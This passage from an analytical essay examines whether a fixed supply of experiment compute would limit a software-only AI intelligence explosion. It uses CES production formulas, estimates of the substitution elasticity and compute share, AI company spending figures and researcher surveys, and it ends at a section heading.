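Most of the data also measure training efficiency, although the equation's variable is strictly running efficiency. The estimate for reinforcement learning measures how much experience a system needs to learn, rather than compute. In image recognition, OpenAI found that running efficiency doubled every 15 months and training efficiency every 16, so using one in place of the other would make little difference. For language models, Forethought cites an informal analysis in which the cost of a given level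 of performance has halved every 3.6 months since late 2021, falling about twice as fast as the compute needed for training. Cheaper hardware and lower profit margins explain part of that fall, but if running efficiency has improved faster than training efficiency, estimates based on training are too low.

Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that growing compute for experiments may have contributed to software progress, but their estimates for vision and the other three fields measure research effort only by the number of authors. Because compute has grown quickly, leaving it out understates the growth of research effort and makes the estimates of r too high.

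## What happens when the compute for experiments stays fixed?

AI researchers mainly learn which ideas work by running experiments, which take compute. In a software-only explosion, the number of automated researchers would grow enormously while the number of chips for testing their ideas stayed the same. Sceptics argue that this fixed supply of chips would stop the acceleration even if r is well above 1.

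In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson presents the argument as a short exchange between a sceptic and a supporter. The sceptic says that nobody can tell from theory alone which changes will improve a model. A company can use its experiment compute more carefully, but beyond some point extra researchers would add very little. The supporter replies that research could still continue at the very high speed it had reached by then. The sceptic answers that ideas get harder to find. Each improvement takes more experiments than the last, so a company that can't run more experiments each month will progress more and more slowly.

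Jones's equation gives the same result, because software improves ever more slowly if research effort stops growing. An explosion therefore depends on whether research effort can keep growing when one of its two inputs, the compute for experiments, stays fixed.

### A formula with two inputs

Economists often describe production from two inputs with a formula in which one number sets how easily either input can replace the other. For AI research, it gives the effort E in Jones's equation as:

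E = [s·K^ρ + (1 − s)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute, L is cognitive labour and E is research effort, each measured as a multiple of its present level, so all three equal 1 today. The compute share, s, is the weight of compute in today's research. If s is 0.6, then 1% more compute raises research effort by 0.6%, and 1% more labour raises it by 0.4%. The exponent ρ determines how these weights shift when one input grows faster than the other.

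After full automation, L grows in proportion to software efficiency while K stays at 1. Progress then accelerates for as long as w·r is above 1, where w is the weight of labour at that moment:

w = (1 − s)·L^ρ / [s + (1 − s)·L^ρ]

With today's mix of inputs, w is simply 1 − s. What happens as L grows depends on ρ.

If ρ is above 0 (σ above 1), compute and labour are substitutes, so a company can make up for scarce experiments with more thought. L^ρ grows without limit, so w rises towards 1 and the condition for an explosion approaches the familiar r > 1. Progress might still slow down at first. For example, with s = 0.5 and r = 1.5, w·r starts at 0.75. If ρ is 0.5, w·r passes 1 once cognitive labour has quadrupled, and progress accelerates from then on.

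If ρ is 0 (σ equal to 1), the formula becomes K^s · L^(1−s), which economists call a Cobb–Douglas function, and the weights s and 1−s never change. More labour always speeds up research, but doubling labour alone speeds it up less than doubling both inputs.

If ρ is below 0 (σ below 1), compute and labour are complements. As labour grows, L^ρ and w both shrink towards zero, so w·r eventually falls below 1 however high r is, and the acceleration ends.

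### The middle case: a discount on r

When ρ is 0, Jones's equation becomes:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · (K^s · L^(1−s))^λ

With K fixed and L proportional to A, the right-hand side is proportional to A^(λ(1−s) − β). It rises over time only if λ(1 − s) is larger than β, or in other words if:

(1 − s) · r > 1

If compute has a weight of two thirds, r has to exceed 3 rather than 1.

Ho and Whitfill applied this condition to OpenAI. Instead of counting papers, they measured the company's own research inputs after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. They then divided the growth rate of software by that of research effort, which is now a weighted average for the two inputs:

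r = g_A / [s·g_K + (1 − s)·g_L]

Each year, compute grew about 3.7-fold (1.3 in natural logarithms), staff 2.3-fold (0.85) and software efficiency threefold (1.1). If the weight on compute, s, is two thirds, the weighted growth of the inputs is 1.15, so r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. When compute is fixed, r is multiplied by 1 − s, which gives 0.32, far below the threshold.

The value of s comes from OpenAI's spending. In 2024 the company spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute's share was 59%. Ho and Whitfill also made a second estimate that counted only research staff, included their equity pay and covered more kinds of research spending. In that estimate compute's share was about 75%, and they used the average of the two.

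Cunningham and colleagues prove that a company's spending shares equal these weights if it chooses the cheapest mix of inputs for a given amount of research. If another dollar of compute brought more research than another dollar of salaries, the company would move money from staff to chips until an extra dollar of either brought the same amount. Even if the company gets the balance wrong, its budget reflects what it believes each input contributes. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training AI models, which fits a compute share of two thirds.

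Their own rough estimate of r is also close to Ho and Whitfill's. They assume software efficiency, staff and experiment compute all triple every year, so r is exactly 1. When both inputs grow at the same rate, s doesn't affect r, but the discount still applies once compute stops growing. Like the paper counts, these estimates leave out ideas from elsewhere, so the true r could be higher.

The same discount would reduce the estimates based on paper counts from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.63. Ho and Whitfill therefore found that a moderate dependence on compute is enough to put all their estimates below 1. Their data support an explosion only if compute matters less than they assumed, or if software has improved faster.

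Other values for the compute share and software progress are possible. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses a compute share of 0.4, based on his guess that researchers with a tenth of the compute would make progress about 2.5 times more slowly. Ho's estimate for Epoch AI is that software progress is tenfold, which is 2.3 in natural logarithms, rather than threefold, which is 1.1. The table varies these two numbers and keeps Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for compute and staff. Its results are new calculations, not published estimates.

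| Software progress per year | Compute share (s) | r | (1 − s)·r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2/3 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 3-fold | 0.4 | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 2/3 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 10-fold | 0.4 | 2.23 | 1.34 |

Only the last combination passes the threshold. To pass it, the compute share has to be below about 0.53 if software improves tenfold a year, and below about 0.16 if it improves threefold. A share below 0.16 is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's spending on chips. With a share of two thirds, software would have to improve more than 31-fold a year, which is towards the top of Ho's 80% interval.

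The estimate of r also depends on which inputs are counted. For tenfold progress, the paper counts imply an r of about 4, or 1.3 after a two-thirds discount. OpenAI's inputs grew about twice as fast as the number of papers, so they give an r of 0.67 after the same discount.

### Complements: a ceiling on speed

With a negative ρ, there is a limit to how fast research can go. As L becomes very large, L^ρ approaches zero and the labour term disappears from the formula. With K at 1, research effort approaches:

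s^(1/ρ)

For example, if s is 0.5 and ρ is −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would make research at most 32 times as fast as today.

Davidson calculated such ceilings with s fixed at 0.5. The last column of the table shows how much lower they are when s is two thirds.

| ρ | σ | Ceiling with s = 0.5 | Ceiling with s = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
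| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2.3 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 | 15 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |

When ρ is near zero, small changes in it have a large effect on the speed-up. With s = 0.5, the speed-up is about a thousandfold if ρ is −0.1 and 32-fold if ρ is −0.2, a difference in ρ that would be hard to detect in most data.

Davidson treats research effort as the speed of progress, which is the same as setting λ to 1. If researchers also get in each other's way and λ is 0.5, a ceiling of 32 on research effort becomes a ceiling of less than 6 on speed. A company could raise the ceiling on research effort by moving chips from other uses to experiments, but doubling K would only double that ceiling.

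The ceiling is the fastest possible pace of progress if ideas stay as hard to find as they are today. As ideas get harder to find, the actual pace falls further below it.

### The argument from manufacturing

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the best-known version of this argument in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They accepted that an explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers were the only input. But they thought AI research also needs data from experiments, and that a company would eventually need more chips, which take physical work to obtain. AI could speed up that work only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor industry, and probably in much of the wider economy.

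Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate for AI research of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, so they looked at other industries. In 2014, the economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated that σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. Erdil and Barnett argued that the same value in AI research would make an explosion fizzle out before software became even ten times as efficient.

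A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and, with s at 0.5, to a ceiling of 5 or 6. Davidson could not tell where the claim about a tenfold improvement came from, but one calculation gives a similar result. It starts with a company that has unlimited labour, so research effort is already at its ceiling, M. By Jones's equation, progress slows to today's pace once software has improved by a factor of M^r. With a ceiling of 5.7, that happens after a 5.7-fold improvement if r is 1, and after a 27-fold improvement if r is 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models. So on this calculation the claim is right only if r is below about 1.3.

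Erdil and Barnett also drew on evidence from research itself. Among the software fields they had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- or fourfold a year. This suggests that compute matters but, as they acknowledged, doesn't show how well labour could replace it. The number of AI researchers also grew quickly over the same period.

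They also pointed out that better programming tools and laboratory equipment had already automated parts of research without dramatically accelerating it. This is evidence that different research tasks are complements, but only indirect evidence that labour and experiments are. AI coding tools were also much weaker at the time. According to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025.

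Erdil and Barnett did not rule out that AI research is unusual in having a σ of 1 or more, but they argued that people should treat an explosion as unlikely until someone shows that AI research is unusual in this way. Since then, Whitfill and Wu have tried to estimate σ for AI companies directly, but they get opposite results depending on how they count experiments.

### Do estimates from factories apply to AI research?

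Davidson heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. If s is 0.5, those estimates imply ceilings of roughly 2 to 100. He accepts that these numbers would count against an explosion but gives several reasons to expect a ρ closer to zero in AI research.

Estimates of ρ tend to be higher over longer periods. Most studies cover what happens within about a year when a business has more workers but the same equipment. Davidson gives the example of a factory that suddenly doubles its workforce, where people get in each other's way at first but managers can later reorganise the work to make better use of them. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that this is why ρ = 0 describes long-run economic growth well even though short-run estimates are negative. Davidson argues that AI systems that think very quickly might reorganise research in days or weeks rather than years.

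The argument supports a higher ρ, but discovering how to do AI research with few experiments might itself take many experiments. And a ρ of 0 would remove the ceiling but not the discount. Davidson writes that the returns to software research are "comfortably good enough" for an explosion if ρ is 0, but with his own compute share of 0.5, r would have to exceed 2, the top of Forethought's final range. "Comfortably" seems too strong, even though applying the whole discount would count some of the effect twice, because Forethought had already lowered that range partly to allow for fixed compute.

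Davidson also mentions an extreme case, which he credits to Greenblatt, in which an infinite number of AI researchers do all the arithmetic of an experiment in their heads. Labour can therefore replace compute completely in principle, so ρ cannot stay negative as the number of researchers grows without limit. This doesn't matter in practice when hardware is fixed, because the AI researchers would themselves run on chips, and a company could use those chips to run the experiment directly with a tiny fraction of the compute.

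The estimates also come from a very narrow range of conditions. The ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold in typical studies, but it would change by many orders of magnitude in an explosion. Economists chose the formula largely because it is convenient to work with, and nobody has tested it over such a range.

A simple calculation supports Davidson here. If s is 0.5 and labour doubles, research effort rises 1.41-fold when ρ is 0 and 1.38-fold when ρ is −0.4. These results are almost the same, but if labour keeps growing, research effort has no limit when ρ is 0 and can't exceed 6 times its starting level when ρ is −0.4. However, this is a reason to distrust every extrapolation, including those that show no limit. It makes the answer less certain but doesn't in itself make an explosion more likely.

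### Would smarter researchers get round the limit?

The economic estimates measure the effect of adding workers, but an intelligence explosion would also bring smarter and faster ones. Davidson expects the gains from intelligence and speed to depend less on compute. He cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. The median answer was six times.

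If that guess is right, it is hard to reconcile with a ρ of −0.4. With s at 0.5, the speed-up would stay slightly below 6, so a company could not achieve a sixfold speed-up even with infinitely many median researchers. With a ρ of −0.2, the company would need about 100 times as many median researchers. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and people who do research for a living may overestimate how much depends on talent.

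A smarter AI that does the work of ten ordinary researchers adds to L but doesn't raise the ceiling. Faster thinking doesn't raise it either, because experiments still take as long to run. Intelligence raises the ceiling only if it helps researchers learn more from each unit of compute, for example by choosing better experiments or stopping hopeless ones early. In the formula, this has the same effect as increasing K. Good researchers do this to some extent, but the estimates of ρ can't show how far superhuman ones could take it.

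Better software might also increase the number of experiments directly. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. Both inputs would then grow with A, and the condition would return to r > 1 for any value of ρ. Whether this works depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. That is a separate dispute, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

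### Are the ceilings too low to believe?

In his most important argument, Davidson works backwards from the ceilings by asking how much faster software would improve if a company suddenly had trillions of superintelligent researchers but only today's chips. They could run smaller experiments, design better ones, come up with much better ideas and optimise every part of the system. After considering these possibilities and talking to AI researchers, he finds a maximum speed-up of less than 10-fold implausible and one of less than 30-fold somewhat implausible.

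He also thinks it makes sense that manufacturing would have lower ceilings. The owner of a washing-machine factory can't test a new production method on a tiny version of the factory the way an AI company can test an idea on a small model. Optimising every step would also bring much smaller gains than it does in AI.

With s at 0.5, ceilings of 10 and 30 correspond to ρ values of −0.3 and −0.2. This is how Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. But the conversion depends heavily on the compute share. A ceiling of 30 requires a ρ of about −0.12 if s is two thirds and −0.27 if s is 0.4. The latter value is within the range of the economic estimates.

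Davidson's judgement is therefore about the maximum speed, and ρ is just a way of expressing it. Nobody has measured that speed. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low maximum, and he thinks this position is worth exploring. Someone who believes AI researchers already spend most of their time waiting for results might find a tenfold limit reasonable.

### Does only one route have to work?

Davidson's last argument is that the formula treats research like a chain, only as strong as its weakest link. In practice, there may be several ways to build much better AI, and a company needs only one that doesn't depend on large experiments. It might learn to predict large-scale results from small tests, build better tools around existing models, or use its models to generate better training data. Each route would have its own ρ, and automated researchers would concentrate on the route with the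 most favourable one.

This is a good reason not to apply a single average to all AI research. But research that uses little compute can support an explosion only if it also has enough room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues explain how progress could come in a "growth spurt" that soon ends. For example, if the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, perfecting it can only double the speed.

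Some parts of AI development also have to improve together. Suppose two processes each take half the compute used to train a model. If automated researchers cut the compute for one to almost nothing but can't improve the other, the total falls by only about half. So Davidson's argument succeeds only if at least one way of improving AI can produce large gains without relying on others that need large experiments.

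### Which input is scarce today?

A commenter on Davidson's post raised a different problem with the ceilings. If a company had today's chips but only one researcher, who thought ten times more slowly than other people, the same formula would imply that billions of superintelligent researchers could make progress only a few times faster than that one person. This is absurd, since today's companies are already much faster than that. One could also use the formula to "prove" that modern chips would hardly help a company with thousands of researchers but only one person with an abacus for computing.

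These examples are mistaken because s, the compute share, would not stay at 0.5. When labour is very scarce, it has nearly all the weight. Suppose that ρ is −0.4 and s is 0.5 today. If labour fell to a thousandth of its present level, s would drop to about 0.06, and adding unlimited labour from that point would speed up research more than a thousandfold. A low ceiling therefore depends on compute already being scarce today.

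Davidson replied that this is roughly the current situation. Companies pay very high salaries to attract the best researchers, while their current researchers keep asking for more compute. Neither input alone seems to be holding back progress, so he considers equal weights a reasonable starting point.

The commenter also tested the formula against the history of AI. Experiment compute had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while the number of people working on leading AI systems had grown by only three or four. If both inputs have equal weight today and ρ is −0.4, a ten-thousandfold change in their ratio means compute's weight was about 98% in 2012. That would imply that hiring more researchers in 2012 was almost useless, which is hard to believe. With a ρ of −0.2, compute's weight would have been about 86%.

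Another commenter objected that compute had also become much cheaper, so companies would have bought far more of it per researcher for almost any value of ρ. Estimating ρ requires comparing the change in the mix of inputs with the change in their relative prices. Davidson still found the historical argument fairly convincing and took it as further evidence that ρ is above −0.2. He thought the argument was weaker if K stands for the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, because that number has changed much less.

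### How late would the limit take effect?

Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. In that range, he expects fixed compute to limit progress only slightly while total cognitive labour is 10 to 1,000 times what humans now contribute, but severely once it reaches 100,000 times. An explosion could then start and continue for a few orders of magnitude before the limit took effect. He stresses that this is a guess and that the limit could come much sooner or later.

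The table shows research speed, as a multiple of today's, for different amounts of labour. It uses Davidson's compute share of 0.5 and leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

| Cognitive labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 18 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 66 | 20 | 5.5 |

Davidson is right that the differences are small for a tenfold increase in labour. With a thousandfold increase, research would be three times as fast with a ρ of 0 as with a ρ of −0.2, though even the lower value would give a dramatic, tenfold speed-up. With a compute share of two thirds and a ρ of −0.2, however, the same increase in labour would make research only about four times as fast.

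A company might also pass through the early stage almost immediately. Chan and colleagues' estimate for OpenAI suggests that the company could run thousands of times as many researchers as it now employs from the first day of full automation, which would already put it in the range where the value of ρ matters. If the first automated researchers were very expensive to run, labour would grow more gradually and the company would reach the limit later.

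Acceleration would end well before research reached its maximum speed. If s is 0.5 and ρ is −0.2, the weight of labour falls from 0.5 to about 0.2 once labour has grown 1,000-fold. Progress would then keep accelerating only if r were above 5. That threshold would be 3 with a ρ of −0.1 and 2 with a ρ of 0. If Davidson is right about ρ but r is below the threshold, full automation would still make progress many times faster at first, but progress would then gradually slow down.

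## Do AI companies' records show that compute limits research?

Estimates of σ from factories may not apply to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from AI companies' records. They found a σ of about 2.6 if research needs compute but its experiments don't have to keep pace with the largest training runs. Extra cognitive labour could then make up for a fixed supply of chips. If experiments do have to keep pace, σ is about 0, and compute would be a hard limit.

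### What did companies buy as chips got cheaper?

Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily use compute in place of labour will respond by buying far more compute for each researcher. If research needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, the company will barely change the mix. For a company that keeps its costs as low as possible, the two-input formula implies:

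ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

K is research compute, L is staff, w is average pay and p is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay. If σ is 1, compute per researcher rises tenfold and the company still spends the same share of its budget on each input. If σ is 2, compute per researcher rises a hundredfold and compute takes a larger share of the budget. If σ is 0.5, compute per researcher rises about threefold and compute takes a smaller share.

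Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their data start in 2014 for DeepMind and 2016 for OpenAI, but cover only the last few years for Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They took headcounts from the data provider PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff. They took pay from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and used job adverts, salary websites and news reports for the rest. They based the price of compute on the hourly rent of the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for how many operations those chips can perform.

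Whitfill and Wu call research compute the coarsest of their variables. To estimate it, they added up the training compute of each company's notable models in a given year and assumed that research compute was a third of the total. They took this ratio from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and applied it to every company in every year.

### Why do the same records give opposite answers?

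The baseline calculation gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, compute and labour would be strong substitutes, and an explosion would require only that r is above 1.

The alternative calculation replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that a company can run:

E = x · (research compute / training compute)

Here x represents how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a company has as much compute for research as for training, it can run one full-sized experiment. If experiments a thousandth of that size are just as informative, x is 1,000 and the company can run 1,000 of them.

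This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ were 0, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments, and software could improve explosively only if ideas became easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since human researchers could then produce an explosion too.

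Both results come from the fact that compute has taken a growing share of the companies' research spending, but one counts units of compute and the other counts experiments. Suppose compute gets ten times cheaper relative to pay while the largest training runs grow a thousandfold. An experiment that uses 1% of a training run's compute then costs 100 times as much. If companies spend a growing share of their money on compute as its price falls, they are probably using it in place of researchers, so σ is above 1. If they spend a growing share on experiments as the price of each one rises, they probably can't do without them, so σ is below 1.

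Whitfill and Wu note that the baseline version has better data. But if the baseline were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not change σ, and it changes σ completely. This is some evidence for the near-frontier version, though both versions could be wrong.

### How robust are the estimates?

Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with different data and methods. The table gives standard errors in brackets.

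| Data or method | σ, counting compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different method of pricing compute | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Using local wages to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

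They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but a different method of pricing compute does change the result qualitatively, lowering the baseline σ from above 1 to 0.89. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12. With a compute share of two thirds, research could then reach at most about 30 times today's speed. The estimate of σ from 2020 onwards is above 1 by less than one standard error.

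The standard errors are also probably too small, because the data cover only four companies. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for the guesswork in their data, the standard errors on the two main estimates rose to 0.66 and 0.42.

The near-frontier estimates look more consistent, but they all assume that research compute is always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments is constant, so the number per employee changes only when headcount does. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed a lot.

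The assumption affects the baseline too, because measured research compute rises whenever a company trains larger models. Companies trained larger models partly because they turned out to work better, and would have bought more compute even if prices had stayed the same. The calculation attributes these extra purchases to falling prices, which could make σ look much higher than it is.

### Do only near-frontier experiments count?

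In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson argues that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, and that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Both inputs to research, labor and experiments, could then grow on fixed hardware.

This assumes that the computing power needed for experiments falls as quickly as the computing power needed to run automated researchers. Many experiments involve training models, whereas automated researchers are models that have already been trained, and a change that makes training more efficient may not help as much with running models, or vice versa. If training efficiency improves more slowly, a shortage of experiments could still hold research back.

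Sceptics reply, more fundamentally, that only near-frontier experiments matter. A company will also use its better methods in its largest training run, so its best model improves along with its experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, better software raises effective research compute and effective training compute by the same factor, so the two increases cancel out. On fixed hardware, the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run would stay the same however good the software became.

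Davidson answers that researchers might learn enough from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of the company's compute, which would raise x in the formula. If σ is below 1 and x grows in proportion to A^ψ, with ψ below 1, experiments grow more slowly than labour and eventually determine the pace of research. Progress then keeps accelerating only if r is above 1/ψ, as with the limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once.

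If r is 1.9, ψ has to exceed 0.53. That means each time software efficiency doubled, researchers would have to learn as much as before from experiments about 30% smaller relative to the largest run. After ten doublings, the experiments would have to be almost 40 times smaller by this measure.

Davidson also argues that past software progress contradicts the sceptics' reply. Over the past decade, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments. If such experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but it didn't.

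This argument is weaker than it looks. The number of experiments that leading companies can run probably matters more than the worldwide number, and Davidson later guessed that the companies' number had fallen only a little or stayed about the same. Companies also hired many more researchers, who could have sustained progress without extra experiments if labour was scarcer than experiments for most of the decade.

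Still, the history is hard to reconcile with a σ of 0, where the scarcer input alone determines research effort. Progress could then have continued with a constant number of experiments only if labour was the scarcer input throughout, and more compute would have been useless. Researchers' constant requests for more compute suggest that it was useful. A σ somewhat below 1 fits the history better, because both inputs would then have mattered.

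A company might also avoid the problem by using better software to reduce the compute its current models need, instead of making them more capable. Training a model of the same ability would then take less compute, so the company could run more experiments close to that size. Davidson has suggested that this could first produce an enormous workforce of AI researchers, who could then build more capable systems. But the methods they had refined in small training runs would eventually have to work in much larger ones.

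### Do small experiments predict large results?

According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available are evidence against a software-only explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, but it is unclear whether they do.

Small experiments can mislead researchers. Sometimes an idea works in a small test but fails in a large one. For example, Whitfill and Wu write that algorithms suited to GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4. A company can catch these failures by running large tests of its most promising ideas, which is practical if most of them succeed.

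Ideas that work only at large scale are harder to deal with, because researchers may discard them after a small test. Interviews with AI researchers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* did not settle how far many small experiments could replace large ones, partly because some new algorithms are effective only at large scale. Automated researchers could find some of these algorithms by testing each idea at several small sizes and checking whether the benefit grows, but they would miss any idea whose benefit appears suddenly at larger sizes.

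To settle the question, researchers could take a large set of ideas, including some that failed in small tests, and test each one in experiments of many sizes. They could then find the smallest experiment that reliably shows which ideas work best in a large training run, and repeat this for an even larger run. If the smallest useful experiment grows in proportion to the largest run, the sceptics are right about near-frontier experiments. If it grows much more slowly, Davidson is right that better software can increase the supply of useful experiments. AI companies may already have some of this evidence in their records of past experiments.

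### How do companies divide their compute?

AI companies spend far more on developing models than on the final training runs that produce them. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final training |
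|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

The rest of the money paid for experiments, synthetic training data, models the companies never released, and other research. The figures overstate how much computation this work used, because chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during a final training run.

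MiniMax and Z.ai can learn from the leading companies which methods work, yet they still spend several times as much on other development work as on final training runs. Epoch AI concludes that copying isn't enough to avoid the cost of experiments. That somewhat supports the sceptics, because learning what has worked elsewhere is a kind of cognitive labour, and it doesn't seem to replace a company's own tests. But it doesn't show what millions of automated researchers could do with the same compute.

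The figures also cast doubt on the ratio of research to training compute that Whitfill and Wu used. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which gives Whitfill and Wu's ratio of one third. But if final training runs cost only about $500 million, most of the "training" money went on something else, and OpenAI spent about $9 on other R&D compute for every dollar of final training, rather than 33 cents. The difference wouldn't affect σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, because the constant in the equation would absorb it. Checking that would require figures for many years, but Denain and Wu have only one period for each company.

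Companies also need compute to serve their users. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute about equally between R&D and serving users in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI's figures suggest that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for R&D in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models, so R&D's share was about 60%.

A company that stopped serving users and moved all its chips to research could therefore roughly double its R&D compute and its maximum research speed, though the gain would be slightly smaller at Anthropic. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity grew more than fourfold in 2025.

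### How much would researchers slow down with less compute?

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) used an informal poll on this question for AI 2027, a scenario about the rapid arrival of superintelligent AI. Six AI safety researchers guessed how their progress would change if they had a tenth of their compute. The median guess was 40% slower, and the guesses ranged from no change to 80% slower.

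Kokotajlo and Lifland thought a cut in compute would slow researchers at leading AI companies more, because their work uses more of it. They guessed that a tenfold cut would reduce these researchers to 40% of their normal speed, and a thirtyfold cut to 22%. If every researcher worked 30 times as fast, each would have a thirtieth of the compute for every hour of work. They therefore estimated that progress would be about seven times as fast (30 × 0.22).

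If ρ is 0 and λ is 1, a tenfold cut in compute multiplies research speed by 10^(−s), where s is the compute share. A guess of a 40% slowdown therefore implies a compute share of 0.22, and a guess of 60% implies 0.4. Both are well below the two thirds suggested by OpenAI's budget. With an r of 1.9, either would be low enough for an explosion.

But the six researchers also guessed that ten times more compute would make them only 18% faster, whereas a ρ of 0 and a compute share of 0.22 would imply about 67%. The two-input formula matches both answers if ρ is about −0.58 and the compute share is about 0.12. That makes σ about 0.63, lower than the 0.7 estimated for manufacturing. However, the ceiling on research speed would still be almost 40 times today's speed, because compute's initial share is so small. Taken literally, the poll supports the sceptics' view that compute and labour are complements,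 but also Davidson's view that research could become very fast.

Six guesses can't support such a precise conclusion. In a separate Twitter poll of 185 people, the median respondent expected to work 1.2 to 2 times as fast with ten times the compute, probably towards the upper end. That is compatible with a ρ of 0. Both polls asked people about their own work. Someone who loses compute can switch to other projects or rely on colleagues' experiments, but a whole company can't do this so easily.

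Kokotajlo and Lifland also ran the survey of eight researchers that Davidson cites. The median guess was that research would go roughly six times faster if everyone matched their company's best employee. Respondents attributed a 3.25-fold speed-up to better choice and interpretation of experiments alone. If they are right, better judgement can partly make up for a shortage of compute. But the respondents, who had all worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, were friends of Kokotajlo and Lifland.

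### What experiments would measure the limit directly?

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and measuring how much each researcher improves an AI system. The best teams at a company may get the most compute, which makes it hard to separate the effects of talent and compute in the company's records. Random assignment would remove this problem. Ho and Whitfill also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones. They acknowledge that a test at the scale of the largest models would need as much compute as training one, so very few organisations could run it. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to estimate σ.

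A trial would have to vary labour as well as compute to measure σ. AI agents make labour much easier to vary, because an experimenter can run 100 times as many agents, but a company can't suddenly hire 100 times as many people. With compute fixed and a compute share of 0.5, 100 times as much labour would make research ten times as fast if ρ is 0, but only about four times as fast if ρ is −0.4. Agents might also duplicate each other's work, which would reduce the gain in either case. Repeating the trial with several compute budgets would help to separate the two effects, because extra agents should help more with a larger budget if compute is the limit.

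No randomised trial of compute budgets appears to have reported results by December 2026. The closest work is METR's (2026) study of how much it costs to make the small language model NanoGPT 1% more efficient to train. METR says that AI agents currently outperform people on small budgets but fall behind on large ones, because the returns to spending on agents diminish faster. Once agents match people at every budget, the same method could measure the returns to fully automated research. To estimate σ, researchers would still have to separate spending on agents from spending on experiments, and they couldn't learn from a model as small as NanoGPT whether near-frontier experiments are necessary.

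## Did past software progress depend on growing compute?

Fixed hardware would limit the number of experiments. It would also stop the largest training runs from growing, and some software improvements bring larger gains in larger runs. If much of the measured progress came from using a few good ideas at larger and larger scale, estimates of r include gains that came from more chips rather than from research. In that case, r on fixed hardware would be lower than those estimates.

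### Hardware and software improved together

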